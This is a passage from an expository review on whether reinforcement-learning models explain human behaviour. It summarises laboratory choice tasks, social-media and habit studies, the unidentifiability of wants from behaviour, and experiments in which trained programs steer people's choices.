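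The score of 60.8 per cent makes this unlikely. For this model, Eckstein and colleagues kept the standard structure, in which the new value of the chosen option depends only on its old value and the latest reward. They replaced the formula with a small neural network that could learn almost any relationship among those three quantities. The network learned a rule close to the standard straight-line one and predicted choices no better, within the margin of error. So the standard formula is about as good as any formula of its kind, and the problem is that one number per option, updated in this way, doesn't contain enough information about the past.

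Letting each update depend on the values of the other options closed about three-fifths of the gap, which supports the idea that people value options relative to their context. Adding memories separate from the model's values closed the gap completely. One of these memories summarised past rewards over both the last few trials and the whole block. It set how strongly the model responded to the next reward, so 60 points could lead to a low value early in a block, when there was reason to explore other options, and a higher one later. The model calculated each new value from the latest reward and this memory, without using the option's old value.

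People in the experiment were also more likely to stay with an option whose reward had just risen, as if they expected the rise to continue. The standard model and its free-form version both predicted the opposite. Suppose one person chooses an option twice and gets 40 points, then 60, while another gets 80, then 60. A learner that averages past rewards will value the option more highly in the second case, even though its reward has just fallen. The models with context or memory reproduced what people did.

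A network with memory can infer from a person's early choices what kind of player she is, and use that to predict her later choices. Some of its advantage in the study could therefore come from capturing differences between people rather than how each person learns. Eckstein and colleagues ran further analyses and concluded that this couldn't account for their main results, though it may have contributed. Participants also received a flat hourly rate with no bonus for points, so the experiment shows how people respond to a score and may be less informative about rewards they care about more.

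### Programs written by AI

A neural network can predict choices well and still be hard to understand. Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, used AI to search for models written as short computer programs that people can read. A language model repeatedly edited programs, and the search favoured the versions that best predicted choices. A further search then simplified the programs that predicted well, without letting their accuracy fall below a set level. The simplest were on average about half as complex as the models researchers had written by hand, and nearly all the programs still fitted significantly better than those models.

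The human choices came from a four-option task with rewards of 1 to 100 points, like Eckstein and colleagues' task. The researchers removed parts of the programs for these data to see which ones mattered. They found that a simpler rule worked as well as the usual gradual updating of the chosen option's value, which the programs had seemed to use. Under this rule, the latest reward overwrites the old value, so after a reward of 60 the option is worth 60. The values of the unchosen options drift towards the average of the person's recent rewards.

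Together, these rules lead to the odd prediction that the latest reward from an option should encourage a person to choose it again, but earlier rewards from the same option should encourage her to leave it. The latest reward replaces the earlier ones in the option's value, but the earlier ones still raise her recent average, which raises the values of the alternatives.

Suppose all four options start at 50 and the person chooses A twice. A standard learner with a learning rate of 0.5 updates A and leaves the others at 50. An overwriting learner keeps a running average of its rewards, which also starts at 50 and updates at a rate of 0.5. After each choice, it moves the other options a fifth of the way towards that average.

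| Rewards from A | A's lead for the standard learner | A's lead for the overwriting learner |
|---|---|---|
| 40, then 60 | 2.5 | 10.3 |
| 80, then 60 | 12.5 | 5.1 |

The overwriting learner is more likely to choose A when A's reward has risen, which matches the preference that Eckstein and colleagues found. Kasenberg and colleagues then looked for the pattern directly by measuring how rewards from each of the previous ten trials affected the chance of repeating a choice. The latest reward made people more likely to repeat their choice, and rewards from two to ten trials back made them more likely to switch, as the programs predicted. The handwritten model predicted neither the outsized effect of the latest reward nor the opposite effect of earlier ones.

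In the usual models of perseveration, the more often a person has repeated a choice, the more likely she is to return to it after trying something else. In two of the programs, however, choosing another option once could erase the tendency to repeat. The researchers therefore checked how often people went straight back to an option after a single departure. The chance rose with the length of the earlier run up to about five choices, and then fell. If the same applied to Ruth, a single queue spent without her phone could break a long run of looking, although a run of key presses in an experiment is much shorter than a habit of months.

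These findings are not fully independent of Eckstein and colleagues', because three researchers worked on both studies and the human task was the same kind. Kasenberg and colleagues also warn that a program can predict choices without matching the process in the brain, and they treat their programs as hypotheses for new experiments. The programs for other species differed from those for humans. Those for fruit flies used an error-driven rule with a varying learning rate, and those for rats combined several interacting learning processes. It is therefore risky to use evidence from animals to fill gaps in the evidence about people, or the reverse.

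### Whether these models still learn from reward

A defender of reinforcement learning can point out that reward plays a large role in all of these models. In Collins's model, working memory records which key was correct. In Eckstein and colleagues' model, rewards determine values, even though old values don't affect new ones. Overwriting old values in this way is a special case of the standard update, with the learning rate set to 1. The standard model allowed that setting, but it didn't allow the values of unchosen options to drift towards the recent average, because in that model they drift back to a fixed starting value.

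How much the objection threatens reinforcement learning therefore depends on how broadly the term is defined. If it covers any process that uses reward to make better choices, these results refine it. Collins challenges a narrower version, the usual theory in neuroscience, in which the brain gradually builds up stored values from prediction errors. Working memory doesn't fit that theory because of its small capacity and fast forgetting, and the habit process doesn't fit because it doesn't estimate reward.

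The same ambiguity came up in the RL Debates, a series of talks and discussions among six researchers that ended in January 2026. Most of them guessed that standard reinforcement learning explains between 10 and 20 per cent of biological behaviour (Sensorimotor AI, 2026). Even Adam Lowet, who spoke in its favour, gave a figure in that range, so an advocate can accept much of the objection. One of his reasons was that the brain structure most associated with reinforcement learning takes up only 1.5 per cent of human brain volume. Collins gave the same range but warned that engineers, psychologists and neuroscientists mean somewhat different things by "reinforcement learning". All these figures are guesses, as nobody has a way to count units of behaviour.

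Another participant, Eli Sennesh, argued that a reward function has little scientific use if all we can say about it is that it is higher when behaviour is better. Lowet replied that models that explicitly build value functions can explain both learning and choice. This reply is weaker for the human tasks described here, where models with other kinds of memory predict learning better, than for research that intervenes in the brain. In Sensorimotor AI's *RL Debates 4* (2025), Lowet presented causal evidence that the brain represents a range of possible values for an option, and described a circuit in the striatum that could do this.

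### Evidence for slower learning from reward

The best behavioural reply to Collins is evidence that people learn from reward even when they would do better not to. In *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* (Ben-Artzi, Pereg and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two coloured shapes, one on the left and one on the right. Only the colour affected the chance of a reward. Some of the 504 people in the first experiment read a story in which a wizard buys leaves for their colour and the wind decides where they land. Everyone had to pass a quiz on the rules before starting.

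The researchers examined trials on which both colours were different from those on the trial before, so that the last outcome gave no reason to choose either. People who had read the story picked the same side again 47 per cent of the time after a reward and 44 per cent after no reward. Without the story, the figures were 48 and 43 per cent. A habit that ignores outcomes would produce no difference between rewarded and unrewarded trials. Rewards also had a weaker but detectable influence two trials later, which suggests that their effects accumulate to some extent.

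Working memory is an unlikely cause, because people with less working memory capacity showed the effect more strongly. Practice didn't remove the effect. When 158 other people did 200 trials of the task a day for three days, reward influenced their choice of side about twice as much on the third day as on the first. Those who relied more on location chose the better colour less often.

The habit in Collins's best-fitting model could produce some of this effect, because it can grow faster after a success. But that faster growth is a form of learning from reward. As with the two-step task, Ben-Artzi and colleagues' results don't show whether people store values or only action tendencies.

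Evidence from the brain is harder to weigh, because researchers often interpret it with the models in dispute. In *Striatal dopamine can enhance both fast working memory, and slow reinforcement learning*, Westbrook, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025) gave 100 people a version of the picture task three times, once each after a placebo, methylphenidate (a drug that increases dopamine signalling) and sulpiride (which blocks some dopamine receptors). People whose brains made more dopamine seemed to rely more on working memory. Each earlier correct response to a picture improved accuracy more on methylphenidate than on the placebo, and the researchers took this as a sign of faster value learning. A habit that strengthened faster with each correct press would produce the same pattern, but their model didn't include such a habit. The drug's effect on the fitted learning rate appeared only in people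 who made more dopamine, and it was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of parameters tested.

Recordings from inside the human brain give more direct evidence of prediction errors. Qasim, Panov and colleagues (2026), in *Hippocampal-cingulate dynamics in the human brain link reinforcement-learning and memory*, recorded from neurosurgical patients who gambled for money while seeing a new picture on each trial. Activity across the prefrontal cortex reflected the prediction error in the patients' winnings. When a result was better than expected, patients were more likely to recognise that trial's picture afterwards. So the brain does seem to compute the errors that value learning needs, but one of their effects is to strengthen memories of single events. A person could later draw on those memories without averaging them into a value.

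Laboratory tasks may also exaggerate the role of working memory because their trials are only a few seconds apart, whereas Ruth may visit a café once a week. Animals and people generally learn more from each experience when experiences are further apart, and *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* notes that this also holds for learning about cues and rewards.

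Wimmer and Poldrack (2021), in *Reward learning and working memory*, compared the two kinds of schedule within one session. Participants learned whether to answer "yes" or "no" to abstract pictures to win money or avoid losing it. Each picture appeared seven times, either within about a minute or spread over about 15 minutes. By the end, people answered correctly 82 to 89 per cent of the time for the packed pictures and 57 to 58 per cent for the spaced ones. Working memory capacity predicted how well people did on the packed pictures (correlation 0.56) but not on the spaced ones.

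The researchers then asked people to choose between pictures associated with reward and pictures associated with loss. One group of 27 people did this after resting for about 13 minutes. Their accuracy was 14 percentage points lower than at the end of learning for the packed pictures and 18 points higher for the spaced ones, so the two were about equal, at 75 and 76 per cent. In a group that waited only two minutes, the changes were smaller and not significant. Learning and testing used different kinds of question, so the size of each change means little by itself, but the contrast between the schedules suggests that a process slower than working memory was involved.

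That slower process could be value learning. A habit of answering "yes" to a picture doesn't directly indicate that the picture paid more than another, though a participant who noticed the habit could use it as a clue. Collins acknowledges a similar result from the picture task. When researchers test people long after learning, without feedback, their choices depend on what they learned slowly, as standard theories predict.

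Working memory can't hold an outcome from one week to the next, so it couldn't shape a habit over months the way it shapes choices over a few minutes in the laboratory. If Ruth goes back to a café after a month because her last visit was good, she has to be relying on something longer-lasting. That could be a learned value, but also a memory of that one visit.

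## What behaviour over months and years shows

An hour-long experiment can't show why Ruth goes back to a café after a month, and its choices between coloured shapes or spaceships don't matter to her. Records of posts, savings and gym visits cover longer periods and choices that matter to people, but researchers usually can't control what else happens in those people's lives. If Ruth posts more photos after one gets a lot of likes, the likes may have reinforced her posting, but she may also be on holiday with more to photograph.

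### Posting for likes

In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) fitted a learning model to about a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three discussion forums. They compared people posting for likes to animals pressing a lever for food. In the model, a person decides how long to wait before posting again. Posting in quick succession takes more effort, but waiting delays the next likes, and people miss out on more by waiting when likes have been plentiful. The model therefore predicts that people post faster in those periods. The model is closer to the policy-based view than to the value-based one, because prediction errors adjust the waiting time directly.

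On Instagram, gaps between posts were about 18 per cent (roughly eight hours) shorter when a user's rate of reward was high than when it was low. On the forums they were 8 to 18 per cent shorter. The model described about 70 per cent of Instagram users better than a model in which each person posts at a constant average rate. That is a weak test, because the rate of posting varies for many reasons. The researchers also tested variants of their model and one based on how animals forage, but not a model in which posting is a habit that strengthens with repetition.

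An experiment tested whether likes cause faster posting by having 176 people post amusing pictures for 25 minutes. The gaps between posts were about 11 per cent longer when each post got 0 to 9 likes than when it got 10 to 19. An outside event such as a holiday can't explain that difference, but the experiment was as short as the usual laboratory tasks.

A later analysis of over 1.2 million posts by about 3,500 people points the other way. Nitsch, Wertenbroch and Plassmann (2024), in *Why People Post*, found that people on Instagram, Twitter and Mastodon posted again sooner when their last post had received fewer likes. They propose that likes indicate status, and that people post when they expect to improve it:

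value of posting = expected status − current status

Suppose Ruth's last photo got 4 likes and she expects the next to get 10, a gain of 6. If the last photo had got 20, her expectation for the next might rise only to 14, a loss of 6. Nitsch and colleagues argue that neither reward learning nor habit predicts what they found.

The two results may be compatible. Lindström and colleagues measured a reward rate built up over many posts and adjusted for the likes on the latest one, whereas Nitsch and colleagues looked at the likes on the latest post. Psychiatric News' *Individuals with depression do respond to social media likes* describes a pattern closer to Lindström and colleagues' result: over 7,500 users of X posted more on the day after their posts had averaged more likes. Ruth could post more in months when likes come easily and still hurry to replace a photo that got few. A model in which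 likes only encourage posting would not explain why she hurries to replace the photo.

Penalties cause a similar difficulty. *What happens when people get downvoted on Reddit?* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which Varad Deolankar, Jessica Fong and S. Sriram followed 17,525 Reddit users for 61 days. Each user has a public score, called karma, which falls when others vote their comments down. The researchers compared losses that changed the first digit of the score, such as 101 to 99, with less noticeable losses of the same size, such as 102 to 100. People who had the more noticeable loss became more likely to comment, and tended to keep commenting more until their karma had recovered. The law of effect predicts that they would comment less. A model with a set point, like the one for thirst, fits the results better.

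Yet when votes pushed an intensely worded comment below zero, the same users tended to use milder language the next time the topic came up. The penalty did not make them comment less, so whether these data support reward learning depends on whether a modeller counts the action as commenting or as using intense language.

### Giving people more attention

Random assignment can rule out holidays and most other outside causes. *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) reports an experiment on 4.9 million Twitter users in 2021. For two weeks, Twitter showed posts by a random third of them more often and more prominently. These users received an average of 724 likes, replies and reposts, against 269 for the others. Over the following two weeks they spent about six minutes longer on the site, an increase of 1 per cent.

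The extra attention was spread unevenly, which the averages don't show. The median user received 8 responses in both groups, so the experiment changed little for most people. Mummalaneni and colleagues estimate that one additional response adds 8.4 seconds of use for the average person and more than two minutes for the most responsive 1 per cent. Boosted users may also have gained followers, which would give them a separate reason to return. The researchers found no systematic sign that this distorted their estimate, but they couldn't rule it out.

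Reddit users are mostly anonymous, so attention there rarely brings them money or fame. In *Paying Attention*, Srinivasan (2023) used automated accounts to add AI-written comments to randomly chosen posts and tracked about 90,000 people for a week. Those who got three extra comments wrote 15 per cent more posts. Six extra comments had no effect on average, partly because other users more often downvoted the comments or accused the accounts of being bots.

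Srinivasan also examined two billion Reddit posts without random assignment. People whose post reached the top fifth for upvotes produced 183 per cent more posts a day over the next month than a comparison group. The increase was sharp and then faded, as it would if one success raised a learned estimate of the reward from posting and ordinary posts lowered it again. A lasting improvement in skill would not fade. Lambert, Saha and Chandrasekharan (2024), in *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?*, found a much smaller difference. In 11 million Reddit posts over four months, people who received positive feedback posted 2 per cent more a day than similar people who didn't. Such matching can miss differences that the researchers didn't measure.

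The randomised studies are strong evidence that attention increases posting, but they don't show whether it does so by changing a learned value or an action tendency. A Twitter user whose posts suddenly do well also has good evidence that people want to read her, and she could decide to post more for that reason, without any slow learning from reward.

### When posting becomes routine

As people repeat an action, it may become habitual and depend less on rewards. Anderson and Wood (2023), in *Social Motivations’ Limited Influence on Habitual Behavior*, reanalysed the Instagram data and found that likes sped up posting mainly among people who posted infrequently. This was only suggestive, because people who post often necessarily leave short gaps between posts. They then tracked 121 Facebook users for a week, checking for reactions about every 15 minutes to establish which ones preceded each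 post. People with weak posting habits posted again sooner after more positive reactions, and people with strong habits did not, though the difference was small. The habitual posters said they cared about reactions at least as much as the others did, so a loss of interest did not explain the difference.

A value-based learner could produce the same result. If she averages the likes from all her posts, the tenth post shifts her estimate by a tenth of the prediction error, and the thousandth by only a thousandth. After many posts, she would seem indifferent to reward even though her posting still depended on it. Anderson and Wood tested whether rewards over the last five posts had an influence, but a week included too few posts to tell.

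Better evidence of habit comes from a 2007 redesign of Facebook that made people's posts more prominent. Occasional posters then posted more, but frequent posters didn't, and the new layout disrupted their posting. Habits depend on familiar cues, so a new layout can disrupt them. It shouldn't disrupt posting that depends on a long average of past likes.

### Savings, gyms and driving routes

Retirement saving offers a test in which reward should teach people very little, because past returns in one account are a poor guide to future ones. In *Reinforcement Learning and Savings Behavior* (2009), James Choi and colleagues studied Americans with retirement accounts at work. Savers whose own accounts had earned higher or steadier returns raised their contributions more than savers who had done less well. The researchers ruled out market-wide events, the effect of being richer, and sensible learning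 about one's own investing skill as explanations. Gossip among colleagues is also an unlikely cause, because it would have to track each saver's own returns. But the researchers couldn't rule out that savers mistakenly expected good returns to continue. People who believe that may save more whether or not they have anything like a stored value for saving.

Anastasia Buyalskaya and colleagues (2023) looked for habits in over 12 million records of gym attendance and over 40 million records of handwashing in hospitals. They used machine learning to find which circumstances, such as the day of the week, best predicted each person's behaviour, and counted a habit as formed when the behaviour stopped becoming more predictable. This typically took months for the gym and weeks for handwashing, so no single number of days applies to all habits. But behaviour can be predictable without being habitual,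 as when someone goes to the gym on Tuesdays because it is her only free evening. The researchers also found that the more predictable gym-goers responded less to a programme meant to increase attendance. This is consistent with habit, but people who already go as often as they can would also respond weakly.

The evidence on travel so far comes from a driving simulator. In *A Bayesian latent class reinforcement learning framework*, Sfeir, Hess and colleagues (2025) analysed choices between a route that always took 5 minutes and one that took 2 minutes with 60 per cent probability and 7 minutes otherwise. The second route averaged 4 minutes, but participants knew only that it could take anything from 2 to 7. Each person made ten choices in the simulator and ten in an online questionnaire, with the two sets one to two weeks apart and in random order.

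| | Chose the variable route when driving | Chose it in the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Drove first | 67% | 70% |
| Questionnaire first | 66% | 43% |

People who had already driven were much more willing to choose the variable route in the questionnaire, so the ten drives seem to have affected their choices for at least a week. The order was random, so stable differences between people are unlikely to explain this. Sfeir and colleagues then sorted people into three groups, each with its own tastes and learning rate. This model fitted better than one with three groups and fixed tastes, even after a penalty for its extra parameters.

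People in this model learn an expected travel time, which is a belief about the road, while their liking for each route stays fixed within each kind of task. The model also leaves out habit, as its designers acknowledge. The analysis covers only 83 of the 103 participants because it excludes people who chose the same route every time, who may have been the most habitual drivers.

### The trouble with producing habits in the laboratory

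Researchers have struggled to show that several days of training builds even weak habits in people, as it should if months of repetition build strong ones. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in which longer training failed to make people more habitual. Nebe and colleagues note that only one earlier study had succeeded with the classic method, and that two larger studies could not repeat its result. Anderson and Wood suggest that the laboratory encourages people to pursue their current goals. People fall back on habit more often under time pressure, stress or fatigue.

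Nebe and colleagues also compared six tasks that psychologists use to measure habits, including devaluation tests and a version of the two-step task. If all six measured one underlying tendency, people who scored high on one should have scored high on the others. The researchers found no evidence of this, and no link between scores on the tasks and people's reports of their habits in daily life.

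There are two ways to read this. The tasks may measure different things, in which case a result about "habit" from one of them says nothing about the others. Or they may measure the same thing badly, because random error weakens any correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of task 1 × reliability of task 2)

If two tasks had a true correlation of 0.6 but a reliability of only 0.3 each, the expected correlation between their scores would be 0.18. A score on one of these tasks is not a sound measure of how strong Ruth's phone habit is.

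### One behaviour, several possible wants

Better tasks and longer records would still leave a problem of principle. Suppose a woman eats crisps on 95 per cent of evenings. She may like them and choose well, dislike them and choose badly, or eat them from habit. A softmax with an added habit strength h can express all three:

P(crisps) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[βd + h]))

Here d is the reward from eating crisps minus the reward from going without. A negative β would mean that she tends to pick the less rewarding option. The last column shows what happens if the crisps go stale and d falls by 1.

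| | d | β | h | Eats fresh crisps | Eats stale crisps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes them, chooses well | 1 | 3 | 0 | 95% | 50% |
| Dislikes them, chooses badly | −1 | −3 | 0 | 95% | 99.8% |
| Eats from habit | any | 0 | 3 | 95% | 95% |

No number of evenings with fresh crisps would distinguish the three. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a general version of this in 2018. A *planner*, p, is whatever turns a reward function R into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. An observer of behaviour can learn at most π, and for any reward function, some planner turns it into π.

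Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't settle the matter either. A perfect planner with a reward for doing exactly what the woman does would produce her behaviour. So would a planner that always does its worst, with that reward reversed. Both explanations are absurd, yet describing either takes little more than describing her behaviour. A true account of her wants and mistakes has to contain enough information to produce the same behaviour, so it can't be much simpler and will probably be more complicated.

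Extra measurements help only if we also make extra assumptions. Offering the woman stale crisps would separate the rows of the table if we assume that staleness makes crisps worse for her. In a similar test that David Neal and colleagues ran in a cinema in 2011, people who habitually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much week-old popcorn as fresh, while people without the habit ate less of the stale popcorn. This test would still miss a mistake that is more realistic than a negative β. If the woman dislikes crisps but craves them because her learned value is too high, she may cut back on stale ones just as someone who likes crisps would. Asking her to rate the crisps as she eats them could expose the error, if her ratings reflect reward.

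We all assume that people mostly choose what they like and wince at what hurts, and these assumptions let us learn a great deal from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that people rely on such assumptions to understand each other, but argue that the assumptions can't come from the behaviour itself. In the dispute over posting, for example, Lindström and colleagues assume that a like is a reward, while Nitsch and colleagues assume that it marks a position to improve on, so they reach different accounts of what the same users want.

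### Imitation, argument and conversion

People also change in ways that don't seem to involve trying something and finding it rewarding. Children, for example, learn a great deal by watching. In a 1965 experiment, Albert Bandura showed children a film of an adult attacking an inflatable doll. Children who saw the adult punished copied the attack less than other children did. The difference disappeared when the experimenter offered the children treats for copying, so those who saw the punishment had learned the actions just as well. A modeller can say that seeing the adult punished lowered the value of the action, which would explain why the children held back. It doesn't explain how they learned the action.

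Argument can change behaviour too. Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues (2020) had some university students read about and discuss the ethics of eating meat, while others did the same for charitable giving. Afterwards, the first group bought meat in 45 per cent of their larger campus food purchases, down from 52 per cent, while the second group stayed at 52 per cent. The first group changed even though no meal had turned out badly for them. A model-based learner could make the same change if she already cared about animals and the reading altered her beliefs about farming. If the discussion made her care for the first time, her reward function changed, and none of the learning rules describes how an argument changes a reward function.

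The usual reply is that social approval is a reward. Students may expect their friends to think better of them for avoiding meat, a child who copies her parents gets smiles, and a woman who has started to call herself a runner runs in the rain because other runners admire it. This is plausible, and the studies of likes show that researchers can test it when they measure approval separately from the behaviour it is meant to explain. But if the runner goes out alone and tells nobody, the reward has to be something private, such as pride, and that explanation is as hard to refute as the unnoticed feelings that Sotala's theory allows.

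Ageing may alter the learning process itself. *Youths’ sensitivity to social media feedback* (da Silva Pinho, Céspedes Izquierdo and colleagues, 2024) applied Lindström and colleagues' model to 16,613 Instagram users. The average learning rate was 44 per cent higher in teenagers than in adults in their thirties. But individuals varied so much that, if the rates followed normal curves, a randomly chosen teenager would have a higher rate than a randomly chosen adult from the older group only about 52 per cent of the time. The model is also poor at measuring individuals. When da Silva Pinho and colleagues simulated users with known learning rates, the model's estimates had a correlation of only 0.18 with the true rates, though they did recover the difference between groups.

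The researchers also ran an experiment with 194 people. A drop in likes lowered teenagers' mood more than adults', but the researchers found no detectable difference in how it affected the two groups' posting speed. Comparing teenagers with adults at one time also doesn't show how people change with age, partly because the adults grew up without Instagram.

Sudden conversion looks like the hardest case for gradual learning. With a learning rate of 0.1, a value of 1 needs seven unrewarded experiences in a row to fall below 0.5, yet some people give up drink or join a religion in an evening. Modellers can explain this as a long, unseen drift in value that ends in an abrupt change in behaviour. If β is 25 and the gap in value between drinking and abstaining falls slowly from 0.1 to −0.1, the probability of drinking falls from 92 to 8 per cent. William James similarly suggested in 1902 that some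 conversions result from motives that have matured below awareness.

Why a convert changes her diet, her friends and how she spends her Sundays all at once is harder to explain, because each has its own history of reward. Sotala's account, in which feelings spread between related concepts, allows for this but doesn't predict which changes will happen together. The drift itself is easier to test. If it is real, people should hesitate more and lapse more often in the weeks before they convert. Checking this would require following many people who don't yet know they are about to change.

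## Laboratory attempts to steer people's choices

Records of posts, savings and gym visits are consistent with several explanations of why people change. A more demanding test of a model is to use it to steer people's choices. If a person's choices follow a known learning rule, whoever controls the rewards should be able to lead that person to a particular option, even if it is no better than the alternative.

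Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, announced an academic competition built on this idea. They contrast *choice architecture*, which influences people through qualitative principles such as the power of first impressions, with *choice engineering*, which relies on quantitative models. In the competition's bandit task, a participant chooses 100 times between two options and earns a cent whenever the chosen option pays, but never learns whether the other option would have paid. A designer sets the schedule of when each option pays, and must assign exactly 25 rewards to each. The designer's goal is to get the participant to choose one option, the *target*, as often as possible.

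Without that constraint, the designer could follow the law of effect and reward the target every time and the alternative never. The constraint makes the two options equally good overall. A participant who always picks the same option collects 25 rewards, whichever option it is, and one who guesses collects 25 on average. A lasting preference for the target therefore has to come from the timing of the rewards.

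The timing of rewards matters because people don't notice rewards they fail to collect. Suppose Ruth picks the target with probability 0.9 at some points in the session and 0.6 at others. On average, she will find 2.5 of the alternative's 25 rewards if they all fall when the probability is 0.9, and 10 if they all fall when it is 0.6. A designer who can predict her choices can therefore time these rewards so that she misses most of them and is less likely to be drawn away from the target.

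There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ ways to place the rewards in advance, so a designer needs a rule of thumb or a model to choose among them. Dan and Loewenstein simulated value-based learners to see how much a model would help. The table shows how often these learners chose the target.

| Basis of the schedule | Fixed in advance | Adapted after each choice |
|---|---|---|
| Target's rewards first, alternative's last | 55% | – |
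| Optimised for value-based learners | 64% | 70% |
| Optimised for a different model of choice | 53% | 52% |

An accurate model helped a good deal, but the wrong model did worse than the rule of thumb. Dan and Loewenstein therefore proposed using steering to compare models of human learning, because a more accurate model should produce better schedules.

### A network that learned to steer

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used the same task but made few assumptions about how people learn. They fitted a recurrent neural network to the choices of 484 people from Dan and Loewenstein's published data. They then trained a second program to steer the network. This program set which options would carry a reward on each trial and was itself rewarded whenever the network chose the target. They used the network because training the program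 directly on people would have required far too many choices.

When 157 new people faced the trained program, they chose the target 70 per cent of the time. The researchers compared this with an even split rather than a control group, but a preference for one side of the screen would have to be very strong to explain the 20-point gap. The program steered the network to the target 76.4 per cent of the time. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the new participants were harder to steer partly because they came from a different population.

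In simulations, the program tended to reward choices of the target often at first and then less often. It assigned rewards to the alternative when the participant was unlikely to choose it. If the participant did choose the alternative, the program briefly rewarded the target more often.

The program used reinforcement learning to learn how to steer choices, but its success doesn't show that people learn that way. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained a program to steer simulated value-based learners, again using a network fitted to the learners' choices. They then tested each program on both networks and measured how often each network chose the target. One of these tests is reported in their supplement.

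| | Network fitted to value-based learners | Network fitted to people |
|---|---|---|
| Program trained to steer value-based learners | 73.8% | 58.1% |
| Program trained to steer people | 55.2% | 76.4% |

Each program did much worse on the network it hadn't practised on. People's choices therefore seem to contain exploitable patterns that this value-based learner's choices lack. This fits Eckstein and colleagues' finding that the standard model misses much of what a network can predict. The comparison would be more convincing if people had faced both programs, and it covers only one version of value learning, with one set of parameters.

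### Mistakes and trust

Dezfouli and colleagues applied the method to two other tasks. In one, people had to press a key when they saw a common signal and hold back when they saw a rare one, which appeared on a tenth of the 350 trials. The program could change only the order of the signals, and it had no information about how the current participant was responding. After training on a network fitted to data from 770 people, it placed more of the rare signals towards the end, when people were more likely to press by mistake. The 139 people who saw its sequences made 11.7 errors on average, against 9.5 with a random order. The difference is small but statistically reliable. The result also shows that steering does not have to work through learning from reward, because the program never changed a reward.

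The other task was an investment game. In each of ten rounds, a participant received 20 units and could send some of them to a partner. The experimenters tripled whatever she sent, and the partner decided how much to return. The researchers first collected data from 232 people whose partner returned random shares. These people generally invested more after receiving a larger share back.

One program played the partner and was designed to earn as much as possible. It began with generous repayments, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Against 209 people, it earned significantly more than the random partner had.

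Another program was designed to leave both players with equal totals. If a participant sends 10 of her 20 units, the partner receives 30, and returning 10 leaves both with 20. If she sends only 4, she keeps 16 and the partner receives 12, so even a partner who returns nothing ends up behind. The program therefore had to encourage people to invest more before it could equalise the earnings. It repaid generously in the early rounds and later in proportion to what people sent. With 155 people, the gap in earnings was smaller than with either the random partner or the program that maximised its own earnings.

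The same method can therefore be used to pursue a fair outcome or an exploitative one, although the participants did not choose the goal in either case. The game does not show why people invested more after a good repayment. The repayment may have strengthened a tendency to invest, or people may have taken it as evidence that their partner was trustworthy. Either would make them vulnerable to a partner who repays generously at first and then stops.

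### The attraction of regular patterns

*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes a competition entry based on a guess about psychology. According to *Behind RaCaS*, the winning team's account of their work, the guess came from informal tests of their earlier schedules, which were fixed in advance and placed the target's rewards early. In the competition, participants given those earlier schedules later chose the target about 64 per cent of the time. Colleagues who tried them kept saying that they had worked out the logic. The team began to suspect that people enjoyed feeling that they understood the pattern, so they designed a schedule that would give people a pattern to understand.

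They called it RaCaS, for "Regularity as Carrot and Stick". At first, every second choice of the target is rewarded. The gap between rewards lengthens during the session until only every fifth choice is rewarded, then shortens again. If the participant tries the alternative, the pattern stops, and it resumes only after she has settled on the target again. The alternative's rewards mostly fall on trials when the target is also due to give one, so a participant following the pattern collects the target's reward instead. Any remaining rewards for the alternative come near the end of the session.

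The team entered two nearly identical versions, which 262 people faced. Across both versions, people chose the target 69.8 per cent of the time, and each version produced a stronger bias than any other entry. The average was 1.16 standard deviations above an even split (the standardised effect size, d), so the standard deviation was about 17 percentage points. If people's scores followed a normal curve, about one person in eight would still have chosen the target less than half the time.

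Participants wanted to collect as many rewards as they could but averaged only about 25, no better than guessing. Those who chose the target between 40 and 60 per cent of the time earned 28 on average, while the rest earned 24.6. People who kept trying both options were more likely to find the alternative's rewards near the end.

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues found that when two options had the same number of rewards, people preferred the one with a regular pattern, even though staying with it led them to miss rewards elsewhere. They argue that models based only on reward are incomplete, because such models don't usually treat a regular pattern of rewards as attractive in itself.

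Although both options were assigned equal numbers of rewards, participants found more rewards per choice on the target than on the alternative. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues describe how this difference could sustain itself: the less often people tried the alternative, the easier it was to hide its rewards, and the worse it seemed when they did try it. A learner that ignores patterns would get caught in the same cycle. For example, a value-based learner with α = 0.2, β = 3 and both values starting at 0 would value the target at 0.50 after ten choices of it, with every second choice rewarded. If the alternative has never given a reward, this learner now picks the target 82 per cent of the time.

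This learner matches people's behaviour less well later in the session. When only every fifth choice of the target is rewarded, the target's value averages about 0.2, and the learner picks it only about 65 per cent of the time. But people's average preference for the target rose through most of the session, even though its rewards became sparser until the sixtieth choice. A liking for regularity could explain this, as could a habit that strengthens with every repetition, as in Collins's models. An experiment that kept the rate of reward the same but scrambled the intervals between rewards would help distinguish the two explanations.

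Even if regularity attracted people, it is unclear why. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues suggest that people may have liked being able to predict the rewards, or liked feeling in control of them. Correct predictions may also have reinforced the choice directly, or people may have disliked risk or ambiguity, which the regular option seemed to reduce. The experiment measured none of these motives. The researchers propose asking future participants how much control they felt and whether they could reproduce the pattern.

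### Who is easiest to steer

*Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) examines how steering changes a person's response to each new outcome, which their average choices don't show. It does this for the two-option task and the key-pressing task by fitting networks with only four internal units.

Li, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, had shown that such small networks can predict choices better than standard models while remaining simple enough to interpret. They express a preference between two options as

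L = log[P(first option) / P(second option)]

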